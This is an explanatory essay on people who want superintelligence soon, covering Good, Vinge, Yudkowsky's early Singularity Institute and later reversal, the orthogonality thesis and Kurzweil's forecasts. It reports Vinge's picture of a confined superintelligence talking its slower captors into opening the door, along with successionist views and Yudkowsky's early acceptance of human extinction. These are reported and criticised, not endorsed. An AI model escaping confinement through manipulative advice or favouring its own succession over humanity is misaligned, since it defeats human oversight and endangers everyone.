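# People who want machine superintelligence soon: their motives and their numbers

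## What it means to want superintelligence soon

Superintelligence is hypothetical artificial intelligence (AI) that far exceeds the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Some people want it to arrive soon, and they write, invest, lobby or do research to bring the date forward. An early example was a British mathematician in the 1960s, and by 2026 at least one company had made self-improving superintelligence its declared aim. These advocates of speed hold that superintelligence should arrive sooner than it otherwise would. The category excludes the many people who talk about superintelligence with certainty, or even excitement, but would prefer it to come late.

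Artificial general intelligence (AGI), a lower bar than superintelligence, is an AI system about as capable as a skilled human across most cognitive work. Researchers disagree about exactly how capable it must be. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, measured with the test batteries that psychologists use on people. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) reserves "full" AGI for a system that does roughly all human intellectual tasks at expert level or better, without supervision. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) reviews several definitions, including one from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and finds most of them inconsistent or unworkable. Definitions of superintelligence vary too. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) requires the system to outperform large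 organisations of humans, which is much harder than outperforming the best individual. So a person who wants an AI accountant next year may want AGI, by some definitions, and still dread superintelligence.

### Good's argument

I. J. Good, a statistician who had broken codes alongside Alan Turing during the Second World War, supplied the usual account of how the one would lead to the other. His paper (scholars date it to 1965 or 1966) is also a plain piece of advocacy. Good (1966), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, began: "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." "Ultraintelligent" was his word for a machine far better than any human at every intellectual activity. The argument has three steps:

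1. Designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than humans can.
2. Those machines would in turn design better ones. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion": a rapid rise in machine ability that occurs when AI systems design better AI systems.
3. Human inventors would then have nothing left to do that machines could not do better, which makes the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention humans need to make.

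Good's third step has a condition, which is that the machine must be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". People who quote him often leave this out, but the film-maker James Barrat includes it in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an excerpt from his book on AI.

The second step of the argument is poorly supported. A machine may well be able to improve on its own design, but Good doesn't show how large each improvement would be, or that the next one would not be harder to find. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) turn this gap into a quantity that researchers can estimate, which they call r, the returns to research effort. It is roughly the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency for each doubling of the research that has gone into it. If AI systems do all the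 research and r is below 1, progress fades because each advance adds fewer new "researchers" than the next advance requires. Progress continues at a steady pace if r is exactly 1 and accelerates if r is above 1.

Chan and colleagues cite estimates that put r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI. If r stayed there and nothing else got in the way, the pace of progress would rise tenfold in about a year and a half, and what now takes a year would take about five weeks. Both are big assumptions. There is little data, and Chan and colleagues list other things that could slow progress: scarce computing power for experiments, scarce training data, tasks that are hard to automate, and training runs that last three months or more. They judge that AI companies have not yet reached the threshold for an explosion but are probably nearing it. Their claim is much more cautious than Good's "unquestionably",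 though the group includes senior people at OpenAI and Anthropic.

### The singularity, and the fears of the people who named it

The technological singularity is the point at which such progress becomes too fast or too strange for humans to foresee what follows. The word comes from mathematics. A quantity that grows exponentially doubles at fixed intervals and stays finite at every date, but under hyperbolic growth the intervals shrink. If the first doubling takes a year, the second six months, the third three months, and so on, the intervals add up to two years, when the formula gives infinity, which is a singularity in the strict sense. Genewein and colleagues point out that people now use the word for any very fast take-off, whether or not the curve has such a point, and that in real systems friction usually flattens growth long before it reaches one.

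Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, was concerned mainly with the loss of foresight. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge (1993) described "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. As of late 2026, about four years of that window remain. He also thought that nobody could prevent it, because every advance in automation brings an economic or military advantage, and a country that bans the work only ensures that someone else gets there first. His argument rests on competition alone, and the only ban he discusses is fictional, from Frank Herbert's novel *Dune*.

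He thinks confinement would not help either. He asks the reader to imagine being locked in a house by captors who think a million times more slowly. Within a few years of their own time, the prisoner would find some "helpful advice" to give the captors that happened to open the door. He also argues that strict rules in the machine's mind would make it less able than machines without them, and that competition would favour the machines without rules.

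Vinge was not glad about any of this, and it would be odd to call him an advocate of speed. He listed human extinction among the possible results and thought it might not be the worst, since machines might keep human-like minds for menial uses, much as humans keep animals. His best hope was that humans would become their own successors by enlarging their own minds. That hope belongs to transhumanism, the view that humans should use technology to overcome biological limits such as ageing and death. Vinge recommended research on linking people with computers, though he knew it would bring the singularity closer. He had hoped to find that route clearly safer and admitted that he had not. He also admitted that he would rather contemplate these events from a thousand years away than from twenty.

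Good himself later stopped wanting superintelligence soon. According to Barrat, he wrote a short autobiography in the third person to accompany an award in 1998, in which he recalled his sentence about the survival of man and said he now suspected that "survival" should read "extinction", because international competition would stop humans from preventing a takeover by the machines. "He thinks we are lemmings," he wrote. Good never published the note, which reached Barrat through Good's former assistant, and it is the only evidence that he changed his mind completely. But he had expressed both hope and worry in his published work for decades. A timeline of early writing on the subject in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012) quotes him in 1959 on a choice between "a Utopia" and "the extermination of the human race", and in 1970 calling for an association to work out safeguards.

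### Expecting, welcoming, hastening

Three invented people make it easier to see which attitude is which.

A person can expect superintelligence soon without wanting it, just as a seismologist can expect an earthquake without wanting one. A hypothetical actuary, Ruth, finds the forecasts persuasive and expects superintelligence by 2035. She thinks it will probably be a disaster and gives money to a campaign to ban it. A real example is Jacob Coxon, who takes the prospect as seriously as any enthusiast does. He worked at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, from which he resigned. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) quotes his public explanation that both companies "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives".

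Anton, a cancer nurse, also expects superintelligence in the 2030s. He believes that it could end most of the suffering he sees at work, provided that it does what people want. He would like to wait, however, so that researchers have more time for alignment, which is the work of making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend. (*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines it in much the same way, with values included and the emphasis on behaviour.)

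Anton can want superintelligence and still want to delay it, though people sometimes hear his position as a contradiction or as a polite form of opposition. Suppose a good outcome is worth 100 to him and a bad one 0, and he puts the chance of a good outcome at 80% if superintelligence comes now and at 95% after ten more years of safety work. Then having it now is worth 80, and waiting is worth 95 minus whatever he thinks people would lose in ten years without the cures. If that loss is less than 15, he should want the delay because he values the result. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) come close to this position in *Intelligence Explosion*. They hold that a controlled explosion would benefit humanity enormously and that an uncontrolled one could destroy everything people value, and they recommend ways to make the controlled kind more likely. Chan and colleagues (2026) name medical cures among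 the benefits that an explosion could bring sooner, and ask governments to prepare ways of pacing it.

When a person expects superintelligence is a separate matter from when they want it. Halima is 61 and has a slow degenerative disease. She wants more data centres, more money for the laboratories and fewer rules, because she hopes that superintelligence will come in time to save her. She is the only one of the three who advocates speeding it up, and also the only one who thinks it is far off. She reckons it will take until 2070 without a push, which is why she wants one.

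A fourth person is easy to mistake for Halima. He opposes a pause but would not spend any money to speed up development. He wants superintelligence to arrive when present trends suggest it will, so he counts as an advocate of speed only if the baseline is a world in which the pause goes ahead. Most quarrels about who is an "accelerationist" (someone who wants technological change sped up) seem to arise because people assume different baselines without stating them.

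### Whose benefit

Anton and Halima could agree on every probability and still disagree about the delay because they count different people's lives. Philosophers distinguish two main ways of counting.

A person-affecting view counts only benefits and harms to people who exist now or will exist regardless of what we choose. On this view, extinction is terrible for those it kills, but it does not harm the later generations who never exist. Delaying superintelligence therefore does great harm if it lets many living people die of curable diseases.

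An impersonal view also counts the lives of people whose existence depends on our choices. On this view, the loss from extinction includes every life that might have followed, possibly for millions of years. That loss is so large that waiting ten years seems worthwhile even if it reduces the danger only slightly.

The first view tends to favour haste and the second patience, but only if other things are equal. A person-affecting thinker who expects an early superintelligence to kill everyone now alive has good reason to wait. Someone who takes the impersonal view may favour haste if the larger existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent ruin of humanity's prospects, comes from something other than AI. On Barrat's reading, Good's opening sentence of 1965 is an argument of this kind, made in response to the nuclear arms race and the other dangers of the period. The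 roboticist Hans Moravec argued similarly in 1988, in a passage that lukeprog reproduces, that intelligent machines threaten human existence, but that sooner or later a virus or an asteroid will too, and a culture that grows fast has a better chance of surviving those.

Moravec wanted a "culture" to survive, but it did not have to be a human one. People can want superintelligence soon for two quite different ends. Halima wants a longer and better life for humans, herself included. Someone else might want successors, believing that machines would think better, spread further or suffer less. Successionism is the view that it would be acceptable or good for machines to replace humanity as the main bearers of intelligence. People can predict this outcome without wanting it. Samuel Butler, the English writer, predicted in 1863 that machines would succeed humans as the dominant power on Earth,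 and he called for every machine to be destroyed. In 1970 Good entertained a case for accepting a world without people. He thought that a world of only unconscious machines would be pointless and so worth zero, but that zero was still better than the many human societies in which most people had lived in misery. Vinge's hope that humans might turn into their own successors falls somewhere between the two ends. How close it comes to either depends on whether a vastly enlarged mind is still the person it grew out of, which Vinge doubted.

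Halima and a successionist might sign the same petition for more computing power. But Halima thinks a future in which machines flourish and humans have died out is the worst possible failure, while the successionist may call it success and will care much less whether the machines obey human wishes. A tally that counts both as advocates therefore combines people who would stop being allies once superintelligence arrived.

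Any count of supporters depends on these distinctions. If a survey asked whether superintelligence will arrive by 2040, Ruth and Anton would say yes and Halima would say no. If it asked whether superintelligence would be good if it went well, Anton and Halima would say yes, and Ruth might too, because the question assumes the good outcome she doubts. Only Halima, who said no to the first question, would say that superintelligence should come sooner. The answers could change again if the survey asked about "AGI" instead of "superintelligence".

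Counting people by what they do is also unreliable, because conduct doesn't always reveal motive. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* describes a company named Recursive, whose website presents its staff as people "pioneering safe, self-improving superintelligence". Their work presumably brings superintelligence closer, but only asking them directly could settle whether each of them wants it sooner or merely expects it and would rather that careful people built it. Any count by employer would have included Coxon until he resigned.

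## Eliezer Yudkowsky and the first Singularity Institute

Eliezer Yudkowsky is probably the best-known opponent of building superintelligence today, but he first wanted it built quickly. In 2000, at twenty, he founded the Singularity Institute to quickly create a mind greater than any human's. Less than three years later he concluded that his first design for such a mind would have killed everyone. He published both his original manifestos and a series of essays on what was wrong with them, while Good recorded his own change of heart only in an unpublished note.

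### The Extropians

He came to the subject among the Extropians, a circle of transhumanists who argued on a mailing list through the 1990s. Their leading figure was Max More, the president of the Extropy Institute. "Extropy" is a play on "entropy", the measure of disorder in physics. Extropians wanted to increase extropy, which *The Extropian Principles* (More, 1998) describes as how much intelligence, information, order and vitality a system has, together with its capacity to improve.

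The Extropians were optimists, partly in reaction to the "doomsayers" of the 1960s and 1970s, who expected population to outgrow the food supply. *Extropianism*, a personal overview, presents the philosophy as an answer to them and points out that wheat became steadily cheaper over two centuries in which the population of the United States rose from 5 million to about 250 million.

Many of them also distrusted governments. In *The Singularitarian Principles*, Yudkowsky (2000) traces his movement back to "transhumanist anarchocapitalism" (anarcho-capitalists want markets to replace the state) and, before that, to libertarian science fiction. People with that background were unlikely to ask a government to slow anything down. Some took their principles very seriously. One member told the list in October 2000 that she had lived for years with an earlier version of More's text, which she found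 easy to remember and chant. In his reply, *Re: v2.5 vs v3.0*, Yudkowsky (2000) asked what she thought of the principles he had written.

### The case for haste

In 1998 Yudkowsky told the list, in *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, that he had borrowed Vinge's *True Names* from a library and read the passage describing the singularity. He thought first that Vinge was right, and then, "I now know how I will be spending the rest of my life." The young Yudkowsky wanted to bring about the singularity, although Vinge dreaded it.

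A few months later Yudkowsky published an essay, "Staring into the Singularity". In *Sites*, his announcement to the list, Yudkowsky (1996) advertised the essay's explanation of why it is futile to discuss life after the singularity, and its "Interim Meaning Of Life", which was "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" Someone who can know nothing about life after the singularity has no obvious reason to hurry towards it. The word "interim" suggests he wanted to hurry because humans had argued about the meaning of life for thousands of years without settling it, so the sensible thing to do in the meantime was to build a mind that could.

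By 1997 he had an argument for this that he considered formal. He reconstructed it in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, one of several autobiographical posts from 2008 that are now on LessWrong, the discussion site he founded. It uses expected utility, which is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, with the results added up. Let p be the probability that life has meaning, in the sense that some outcomes really are better than others. The value of building a superintelligence is then:

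p × (its value if life has meaning) + (1 − p) × 0

The second term is zero because, if life has no meaning, no outcome is better than any other. The sum for not building a superintelligence has the same zero, so it doesn't affect the choice, and a person can reason as though life certainly has meaning. A superintelligence would then work out what that meaning is and act on it, so building one is right if anything is. Yudkowsky told people who thought the machine would wipe out humanity that they meant either that this was right or that nothing was right, and then they had no grounds for objecting.

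*The Singularitarian Principles* adds practical reasons for hurrying. Together with the philosophical argument, they come to this:

1. People die every day whom a superintelligence could save. Yudkowsky's figure is 150,000 a day, or about 55 million a year. He expected a superintelligence to end poverty, torture and old age as well, and he hoped that all four of his grandparents would live to see it.
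2. Other technologies may destroy humanity first. He was most afraid of nanotechnology, meaning machines that work on the scale of molecules, which he thought would inevitably lead to a very short war across the whole planet. Sooner or later someone would create either a superweapon or a superintelligence, and people could choose only which came first.
3. A sufficiently intelligent mind would discover what is right and do it.
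4. So the singularity should come as soon as possible.

The argument depends mostly on the third premise. Anton, the nurse in the previous section, wanted to wait because safety research would make a good outcome more likely. If every superintelligence does what is right, that research is unnecessary, and the chance of a good outcome is the same whenever the machine arrives. Delay would then mean more deaths with no benefit. (In Nick Bostrom's later model of when to launch superintelligence, lives are also lost to delay, but waiting can reduce the danger.) Yudkowsky added that any serious attempt at delay would only drive the work into secret programmes run by "rogue states or terrorists".

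Yudkowsky supported the third premise with the history of ideas. A Neanderthal could not have followed a modern moral argument, and Yudkowsky thought that he himself would have got everything wrong without what he had learned in the previous five years. A greater mind would presumably find arguments that no human has thought of. He wrote, "Intelligence is the essence of morality." His argument is a fair reason to expect a smarter mind to know more about ethics, but it leaves open whether that mind would care about acting ethically.

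The text is dated as revised in April 2001, and by then he was hedging. He thought it "probably true" that superintelligent meant "super-ethical", but "unknown" whether such ethics would involve kindness towards humans. He was willing to accept the result even if they did not. Even if every superintelligence were certain to exterminate humanity, he wrote, creating one "might still be a goal that all of humanity could share", because he thought it less pointless to die making something better than to die of old age. This is close to successionism, though he found that outcome much less attractive than a utopia in which humans lived and grew forever.

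The second premise looks weaker now, since more than a quarter of a century later nobody has fought a war with nanotechnology. Although Yudkowsky expected such a war, he opposed any ban on nanotechnology. He argued that a ban in the democracies would leave the field to worse people, and that transhumanists who feared AI would retaliate by trying to suppress AI. He also thought a law on nanotechnology would soon grow into a law on everything else, including AI, so he was partly defending his own project. Finally, he did not trust himself or anyone else to know which technologies the future would need, and he compared suppression to steering a car by shooting out its tyres.

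### A movement and an institute

Yudkowsky wanted to build a movement as well as make an argument. The word "singularitarian" already meant someone who advocated the idea that technology would cause a singularity. He redefined it as someone who thinks greater-than-human intelligence is desirable and works to create it. He gave rough scores for this work, with 25% for helping when an opportunity arises, 50% for looking for opportunities, and 80% for planning and creating them.

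Singularitarians also had to be willing to share the fate of everyone else. A woman who hoped to be the first to move her mind onto a computer and leave the rest of humanity behind would not qualify. A person who expected the singularity to exterminate humanity could qualify, but only if they expected to die too.

It is hard to say how many people called themselves Singularitarians. There were enough that Worley edited a list of common questions, *Singularitarian FAQ 1.0 (1.16)*, and mentioned in it how much e-mail he was getting. Yudkowsky conceded that for many of them activism might consist of waiting for something to do. Some people still use the label. Transpolitica's *The Singularitarian Stance* mentions that its writer has "Singularitarian" on a business card.

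On 1 January 2000, Yudkowsky proposed a project to bring about the singularity. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky 2000) argued that open-source AI, with code that anyone could use and improve, would start an AI industry, which would lead to the singularity. The target date was 2010 if work began soon. The plan also proposed an institution to pursue this, and the Singularity Institute was founded in July, with Brian Atkins as its first funder. The plan was out of date almost at once. The Institute did not intend to develop its AI in the open, and Yudkowsky began to doubt that it needed an industry at all. Instead, the Institute would write the AI itself as soon as it had enough money.

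### The premise he gave up

Yudkowsky's first doubt came in the same year and concerned Atkins, as he describes in *That Tiny Note of Discord*. Atkins was paying for the project, and he would presumably still prefer not to die if life turned out to have no meaning. The second term of the 1997 formula was not zero after all, because people have preferences about what happens to them even if nothing is objectively right. They would have a reason to oppose Yudkowsky's machine and support a rival that respected those preferences.

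Yudkowsky took this for a minor flaw and set out to fix it with a fallback morality, which programmers would write into the machine in case it found no morality of its own. To do this he had to think about what that morality would contain, a subject he had until then left to the superintelligence.

Yudkowsky called the result Friendly AI, an early name for much of what people now call alignment. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* described how to design a benevolent machine, but his strategy hardly changed. According to *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, he had spent the years from 1996 to 2000 wanting any superintelligence at all, by every available method at once. In 2001 he dropped that idea but still intended to start programming as soon as the money arrived. He blames this on having retreated gradually. He admitted a 10% chance of error, then a 20% chance, so he never had one large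 shock that would have made him rethink the plan, and each small one left him time to repair his reasons for it.

The big shock came in 2002, while he was trying to write a science-fiction story whose plot needed a physical effect that was not a mind and had not evolved, but that forced the world towards a particular outcome. In *My Naturalistic Awakening* he says that human intelligence, natural selection and this invented effect led him to the general idea of an "optimization process", which is anything that steers the future into a narrow range of possible outcomes. On this account, intelligence can be directed at any outcome. He looked again at his 1997 design and saw that, so far as it was coherent, it would have turned everything within reach into general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run.

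*My Best and Worst Mistake* suggests that he took six years to see this partly because he had refused on principle to define intelligence. He had watched AI researchers define it as something narrow, like logical deduction, then build a simple program that did it and announce success. He preferred to rely on his intuitive sense of the word. Since he never spelled out what the word covered, he never had to notice that he was including goodness in it. He thinks the refusal also helped him, because he didn't expect a simple answer and so kept studying, reading widely in neuroscience and evolutionary biology.

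*The Magnitude of His Own Folly* describes how he then stopped. He had to admit that he was not ready to write code, and he says he lost standing as a result among people who judged a project by its programmers. He had known that nanotechnology could kill everyone, but he had never really believed that the singularity itself could go wrong. He had also compared himself with his rivals, as if the best available project were bound to succeed. He now believed that the problem has a fixed difficulty, and that even the most careful team will die if it falls short.

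All of this is recollection, and Yudkowsky warns against relying on it. He cannot stand to reread his early writing, he is unsure of the order of some events, and people who were there have already corrected him once. Documents from the time do fit the outline, since the 1996 slogan is unhedged and his 2001 revision of the principles includes several hedges.

### Intelligence and goals

The philosopher Nick Bostrom later gave the idea behind this reversal a name, the orthogonality thesis: almost any goal can go with any level of intelligence. (Orthogonal lines are at right angles, so a point's position along one says nothing about its position along the other.) A simple model of a decision-making machine shows why someone might believe it. The machine picks whichever action a gives the highest value of:

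Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

Here o is a possible outcome, P(o | a) is the machine's estimate of how likely that outcome is if it does a, U(o) is the score its goals assign to the outcome, and Σ means adding up the products for all the outcomes. Greater intelligence improves the estimates and widens the search for actions, but it doesn't change U. If U counts paperclips, the machine will use everything it knows about physics and human psychology to make paperclips, even though it may understand better than any philosopher why people object. The "almost" allows for odd cases, such as a machine whose goal is to be stupid, which would not stay intelligent for long.

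Yudkowsky had once assumed that the machine could work out a better U for itself. In *Could Anything Be Right?* he points out that he had avoided asking where the machine would get its procedure for discovering morality. It might use a second procedure to find that one, and a third to find the second, but the chain has to begin with something the programmers put there.

The thesis is only a claim about what is possible. That is enough to refute the third premise, which was about every sufficiently intelligent mind, but it doesn't show that a superintelligence would be dangerous in practice. Yudkowsky also needs the claim that good designs are a tiny fraction of the possible ones, which he asserts in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* without arguing for it there.

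Some moral realists, who hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them, still defend the third premise. They argue that a mind with general intelligence can reason about anything, so it would be strange if it mastered physics but never noticed that suffering is bad. Humans seem to be an example, since natural selection shaped them to reproduce, but their general ability to reason led them to moral conclusions that don't help them do so. A more modest version of the argument concerns only the machines engineers are trying to build, not every peculiar mind that could exist in principle. On this version, engineers are trying to build rational machines that respond to good arguments, and if there are good arguments in ethics, the machines will respond to those too.

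Even if moral realism is true, the case for haste also requires that a machine be able to discover moral facts and that discovering them change what it wants. Yudkowsky took the second point for granted in 1997, when he thought of "should" as binding any mind that grasps it. Many realists reject that, since people often seem to know what is right and fail to do it. Humans are also weak evidence for it, because evolution gave them sympathy as well as reason, and their moral reasoning could draw on that sympathy. The modest version is more plausible, but it makes the outcome depend on whether engineers succeed in building one particular sort of mind, which is a reason to give them time.

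### What he kept

Yudkowsky did not give up the motives behind his first two premises. He still calls the lives at stake and the survival of intelligent life "righteous" reasons for speed, and says only that nature is indifferent to them. He also remained interested in enhancing human minds. In a December 2002 message, which a reader quotes in a comment on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he offers his ideas to anyone willing to spend at least $100 million a year on enhancement.

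Yudkowsky still wanted a superintelligence, and his *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) set out what a Friendly one should aim at. In the terms of the previous section, he had moved from Halima's position to Anton's. The Institute later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and its position changed in the same way. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues) gives the Institute's aim as reducing the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion.

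In 2008 another reader (apparently Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind) raised a practical difficulty with this. Making an AI friendly would probably take longer than making one powerful, so a group that insisted on solving friendliness before building a powerful AI was unlikely to be the first to build one. In his essays, Yudkowsky explains why his own project should not hurry, but he offers no way to stop anyone else's. In 2008 he still thought the standard arguments against government regulation of technology were more or less correct.

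He has since changed his mind about that as well. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares, the Institute's president, argue that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. They call for an international agreement to halt the work everywhere, and governments would have to enforce it.

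## Ray Kurzweil: exponential trends and longer life

Ray Kurzweil has probably persuaded more people to look forward to superintelligence than anyone else. He is an American inventor, born in 1948, who worked on music synthesizers, early text-recognition software and devices for the blind. Several of his books have been bestsellers, and he has worked at Google since 2012. He still believes that a superintelligence would be good, as Yudkowsky once did. He also still expects AI to match humans by 2029, as he predicted in 1999, and he has expected the singularity in 2045 since at least 2005.

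Kurzweil only loosely fits the definition of an advocate of speed. He thinks progress follows a law, so people can do little to speed it up, but he objects to holding it back. When the computer scientist Bill Joy called for humanity to give up its most dangerous new technologies, Kurzweil agreed that they were feasible but opposed giving them up. So he resembles the man in the first section who opposes a pause and wants superintelligence to arrive when present trends suggest it will, though his reasons for wanting it are closer to Halima's.

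### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, sets out the argument roughly as follows:

1. In any process of evolution, each stage supplies better tools for the next. Kurzweil counts technology as a continuation of biological evolution, since engineers use today's computers to design tomorrow's.
2. The process therefore speeds up, and its results grow exponentially.
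3. Success attracts money, so the rate of growth itself rises.
4. Every particular method runs out in the end. Engineers then switch to another method, and growth carries on.

His main evidence is a chart of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. It plots each machine's date against the instructions per second that $1,000 would buy, adjusted for inflation. The machines range from the mechanical devices of the 1890 US census to the personal computer and span five successive technologies. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, applies only to the fifth.

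The vertical scale of the chart is logarithmic, so each tenfold increase takes up the same height. Suppose that $1,000 buys a thousand calculations per second and that the figure doubles every year. After ten years it is 1,024,000, after twenty about 1.05 billion, and after thirty about 1.07 trillion. On an ordinary chart tall enough for the last figure, the first twenty years look flat. On a logarithmic chart each decade adds the same height, about three tenfold steps, and the points form a straight line. In symbols, if a quantity starts at N₀ and doubles every T years, then

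log N = log N₀ + (t / T) × log 2

which is the equation of a straight line in t, with a steeper slope for a shorter doubling time. Kurzweil's own points curve upwards even on this scale. He puts the doubling time at three years between 1910 and 1950, two years until 1966, and one year by 2001.

He also offers a small mathematical model, in which W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers and V is the computing power that a fixed sum buys. He assumes that V is proportional to W, and that W grows at a rate proportional to V. Then dW/dt = kW, so both grow exponentially. He gets the upward curve by adding that people also spend exponentially more on computers. He takes for granted that k stays fixed, so that a unit of computing always adds the same amount of knowledge. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion has the same gap.

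### From computing power to 2029 and 2045

Kurzweil estimates the brain's capacity by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. His formula for the trend in computing power gives about 2.5 × 10⁹ calculations per second for $1,000 in 2000. His estimate for the brain is about eight million times larger, a difference of 23 doublings. At roughly one doubling a year, $1,000 should buy the computing power of a brain in about 2023, which is the date he gives.

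As long as computing power keeps doubling, even large errors in this method cause only limited delays. If matching the brain takes a thousand times more computing power than Kurzweil thinks, he has to wait for only about ten more doublings.

Kurzweil says hardware alone isn't enough. In 2001 he thought the best way to develop the software was to copy the brain's design, and he expected robots the size of blood cells to scan brains from the inside by 2030. He seems to have allowed the years between cheap hardware and 2029 for this work, but no formula gives the length of that period.

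Kurzweil bases the later date on an estimate in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) that in the mid-2040s $1,000 will buy as much computing as all human brains together. If people spend a trillion dollars a year on computers, each year's purchases will then have a billion times the capacity of all human brains, which he considered enough to call a singularity. But an exponential curve has no special point, and Kurzweil concedes that growth stays finite, so 2045 depends on the threshold he chose. The gain he predicts has also varied. PC Gamer reports that in 2024 he predicted a millionfold expansion of intelligence by 2045, while Lifeboat Foundation's *The Singularity Countdown*, a summary of a later podcast, gives a thousandfold. With yearly doublings, a thousandfold gain takes ten years and a billionfold gain takes thirty. The figures may measure different things, but it is odd that he predicts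 them all for the same year.

### Longer life, merger and a lost father

The benefit Kurzweil talks about most is "longevity escape velocity", the point at which medical research adds more than one year to people's remaining life expectancy for every year that passes. A man of 78, for example, might have ten years left on average. If a year of research adds three months to that, he will have nine and a quarter years left at 79. If it adds fourteen months, he will have slightly more than ten, and his remaining life expectancy will keep growing for as long as research keeps up that pace.

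Kurzweil himself is 78. Nautilus' *Ray Kurzweil Still Lives in Utopia* (2024) reports that in his 2024 book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, he puts the threshold at 2030 and suggests that the first person to live to 1,000 may already have been born. In July 2026, Ynetnews' *‘By 2032, we will defeat aging’* gave his date as about 2032. He accepts that accidents, violence and infections would still kill people. He bases his hope on AI, which he expects to search through millions of molecules and simulate their effects instead of waiting for slow laboratory work.

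Kurzweil's forecast of longer life is his weakest. As Ynetnews points out, the great gains in life expectancy came from vaccines, antibiotics, sanitation and fewer infant deaths, and they have slowed in the longest-lived countries. Saving a baby adds decades of life, but curing an 85-year-old of one disease adds much less because he is still at risk from several others. Most treatments for ageing itself are still being tested in cells, animals or early human studies. Even if a drug worked, proving it would take years, because researchers would have to wait to see whether people aged more slowly. In 2009, Kurzweil predicted that technology would restore him to a biological age of 40 by 2024.

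If he were right, however, a delay of even a few years would mean that many people now living died just before the threshold and missed everything after it. Someone with a person-affecting view therefore has a strong reason for haste, provided that the machines are safe. Nick Bostrom later included the loss from such delays in a formal model.

Kurzweil expects superintelligent machines to be safe partly because he expects people to merge with them. He wants us to connect our brains to computers, and the jacket of his 2005 book calls this merger "the essence of the Singularity". When the journalist Paris Martineau asked him on the podcast network TWiT how people would avoid losing their jobs to AI, he answered that they would become much smarter themselves, though he thought everyone might also need a stipend. He expects the non-biological part of our intelligence to outgrow the biological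 part by an enormous margin, but he calls the result a human civilisation. People who want machines to replace humanity might welcome the same future and call it replacement.

Kurzweil expects machines that stay separate from humans to respect the species that made them. Nothing in the law of accelerating returns supports this. The trend concerns how much computing people can buy, and under the orthogonality thesis a very capable machine could have almost any goal. His expectation is close to the premise that Yudkowsky gave up in 2002.

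He also has a private motive, which the science writer Adam Becker describes in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a chapter of his book *More Everything Forever*. Kurzweil's father, a conductor who had fled Austria in 1938, died of a heart attack in 1970, when Kurzweil was 22. Kurzweil has kept fifty boxes of his father's letters, music and bills. He hopes that an AI will one day use them, along with DNA from the grave and the memories of people who knew his father, to produce something he can talk to. He has already made a crude version by loading his father's writings into a language model, which replied "Love" when he typed in a question about the meaning of life. The model finds the best answer among things his father wrote.

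Kurzweil accepts that a philosopher could deny that such a copy is his father, but he has argued that it would be more like his father than his father himself would be if he had lived. That may be true of how the copy would talk, since old age would have changed the living man. But if the copy is someone else, it doesn't benefit his father, even if it gives Kurzweil company. The hope of longevity escape velocity avoids this problem because it concerns people who are still alive.

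### Do the trends show what he thinks?

Kurzweil extends his law far beyond computers. He has plotted the great events of evolution and history, from the first cells to the internet, and found that the gaps between them shrink steadily toward the present. Becker replies that the same pattern would appear because people remember recent events better. They can name many events from the last century, a few from the fifteenth, and hardly any from the seventh. Anyone who lists "major" events will therefore space them more closely near their own time, and a scholar in 1500 could have drawn a similar chart that predicted a crisis shortly after 1500. Kurzweil did take milestones from fifteen sources, but they all share the same vantage point in time. His own list leaves out gunpowder, Newton's physics, the germ theory of disease and the railway, and most of its biological entries are steps toward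 humans, as if humans were the goal of evolution.

This objection doesn't apply to the computing data, which Kurzweil measured rather than recalled. The economist William Nordhaus, who is sceptical about the singularity, has charted the same trend. *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus, 2017) estimates that the energy needed for a computation has fallen by a factor of ten trillion since the ENIAC, a 1940s computer. The difficulty with the computing data is that the trend may not last.

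Growth that meets a limit usually follows an S-curve, and the early part of an S-curve looks exponential. In the standard version, the growth rate is r × (1 − x/K), where r is the rate with no ceiling, x is the current size and K is the ceiling. At 1% of the ceiling, the rate is still 99% of r, so the ceiling is hard to detect from early measurements. At half the ceiling, the rate is half of r. Kurzweil knows this and says that a new technology takes over whenever an old one levels off, as has happened four times in computing. He expected Moore's law to end by 2019, with carbon nanotube circuits as a likely successor.

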